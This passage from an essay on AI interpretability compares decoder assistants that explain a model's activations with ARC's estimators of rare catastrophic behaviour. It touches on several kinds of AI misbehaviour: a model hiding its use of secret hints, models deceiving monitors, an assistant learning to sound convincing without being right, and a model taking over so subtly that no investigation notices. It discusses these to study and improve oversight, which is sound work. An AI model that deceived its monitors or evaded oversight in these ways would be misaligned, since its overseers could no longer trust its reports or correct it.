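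With enough training on web text, the assistant was about as accurate on the test questions as LatentQA, an earlier method in which a similar decoder reads the activations directly. Reducing the activations to 16 concepts per token therefore did little harm on this task, although it did more harm on some complex tasks. When asking a model about secret hints didn't reveal that it had used them, the assistant still detected that it had.

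*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a forum post by one of the researchers, presents this as a compromise between Gao's ambitions and the practical approach of Nanda's team. Training the assistant to predict a model well rewards it for understanding the model completely, and according to the post, a large enough assistant with enough data should reach that understanding. People would then get answers they can often check.

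Vafa's orbit network predicted well without any sign of Newton's law, which is a good reason to doubt that prediction leads to complete understanding. An assistant could similarly learn many regularities in a model's behaviour without learning the algorithm behind them, and it would be most likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. The assistant is itself a neural network with billions of weights, so explaining how it reached its answers would raise the same problem of understanding a large network.

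### Fluent answers that may be false

When Llama refuses a harmful request, its stated reason is typically concern for the user's safety. In some cases, the decoder's explanation was legal liability instead. Huang and colleagues checked the encoder's list and found that concepts associated with liability were active. They suggest that liability may be a hidden influence on the refusals, but describe such uses of the assistant as speculative.

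The active concepts show that the decoder had some basis for its answer, but not that liability caused the refusal. A model could represent liability whenever someone mentions a crime and refuse for another reason. One could test this by removing the liability concepts from Llama's activations and seeing whether it still refused. Without such a test, the decoder's explanation might be no more faithful than Llama's own, because the decoder is also a language model and can write a plausible reason whether or not the activations support it.

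The training gives only limited protection against this. Researchers can check answers to questions about what a model will do next. To find out what Llama assumed about a user, Huang and colleagues kept only conversations in which it answered several questions consistently. Researchers have no similar way to check an explanation of why a model refused.

Even the labels on the concepts can mislead. People read short descriptions written by another automated system, while the decoder receives the concepts as vectors. In one test conversation about whether Llama assumed that the user was male, the concepts listed as relevant had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These names are probably connected with being male, but someone reading only the labels could easily miss the connection. Huang and colleagues score labels by how well another model can use them to predict when a concept will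 be active, so a label can score well and still be unclear to a person.

Even an accurate assistant can give mostly false warnings if deception is rare. Suppose an assistant catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one reply in 100 is deceptive, then among 10,000 replies it will flag 95 deceptive ones and 495 honest ones, so only about 16% of its warnings will be correct.

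A comment under *Returning to ARC* shows how hard it can be to judge a fluent report. The commenter posted a summary, written by the AI model Fable, of a tool that had supposedly calculated the accuracy of ARC's 432-weight network exactly from the weights. The tool's figure, 0.953019, matched the sampled estimate to every digit. But a sampled estimate has random error, and reducing that error to about one in a million would take about 45 billion samples. Unless the commenter used that many, such a close match might mean that both figures came from the same sample. Other readers couldn't check because the code was private, though the commenter offered ARC access.

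### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

Mathematicians have had to decide how to treat a result that no person can check by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries.

A person can follow the plan of the proof without checking the arrangements. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Appel and Haken showed that it must contain at least one arrangement on their list. For each arrangement, the computer showed that one could replace it with something smaller, colour the resulting map with four colours, and use that colouring to colour the original map with four. So the original map needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption.

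Someone who knows only that a computer confirmed the theorem knows that it is true, but someone who can follow the plan also understands part of the reason, including what the computer had to check and why checking it was enough. Neither can explain why all the arrangements on the list are replaceable without going through them one by one.

Mathematicians also trust the theorem because in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a general-purpose proof checker could verify step by step. People still have to trust the checker, but many other proofs depend on it, and its central part is small enough for experts to examine. No comparable check exists yet for ARC's estimators or Huang's assistant. Their answers are estimates, and new evidence could show that they are wrong.

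People relied on knowledge they couldn't check for themselves long before computers. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He argues that if you have good reason to believe that someone else has good reason to believe something, you have good reason to believe it too. He also thinks we must accept either that people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or that the knowledge belongs to the community rather than to any one person.

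Hardwig's argument supports the idea that someone can know from a well-tested estimator that a model is unlikely to fail, but this doesn't mean they understand the model. A patient may know from her doctor that a drug is safe without knowing how it works. On Kelp's account, understanding requires knowledge that fits together, and someone who knows only a single probability has little to connect it to.

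Each part of the physics experiment made sense to at least one of the physicists, so the group understood it even though no member understood it all. Under ARC's proposal, however, a formal explanation a billion numbers long might have parts that no human understands. The community would then have a complete understanding only if it counted the algorithm as a member. Whether the algorithm understands the network because it can use the explanation to make accurate estimates is much the same question as whether the clerk understands the network. The algorithm has a better claim than the clerk, because it can answer questions about the network's overall behaviour without working through every input.

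### What a person would still have to understand

Even with a perfect estimator, someone would have to understand the question they were asking. If they asked how likely an investigation was to find something horribly wrong, the correct answer would be low, and falsely reassuring, if a model had taken over so cleverly that no investigation would notice. The reply on ARC's behalf acknowledges this gap.

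Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that anyone can fully specify what it means for an AI system to act as people intend. Judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted might require knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether changing circumstances justified departing from the instructions. The commenter argues that a complete account of the system's calculations wouldn't settle these matters, because they depend on people and circumstances outside it. This seems right, but the limit applies to every kind of explanation of a network, including one a person could fully understand.

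People also have to understand the checking procedure well enough to know when to trust it. They can compare an estimator with sampling on events common enough to count, although an estimator that works on those may still fail on rarer ones. They can also hide a fact in a model and see whether an assistant finds it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests training assistants to make claims that humans can test, or rewarding them for how well people do with their help, using another language model in place of the people. The first is safer, because an assistant trained to satisfy a language model could learn to be convincing without being right.

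Finally, when a machine holds the explanation, a person needs a high-level description that summarises what it has found. The summary has to help them decide what to ask next and recognise an answer that doesn't make sense. A weather forecast is only as good as the large-scale quantities it uses, but this summary doesn't have to support every prediction by itself, because the machine still has the details.

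In ARC's example, the summary would be that the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold. Someone who knows only the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ can accept or reject it, but with the summary they can also ask what might make all three conditions hold at once and whether an attacker could cause that.
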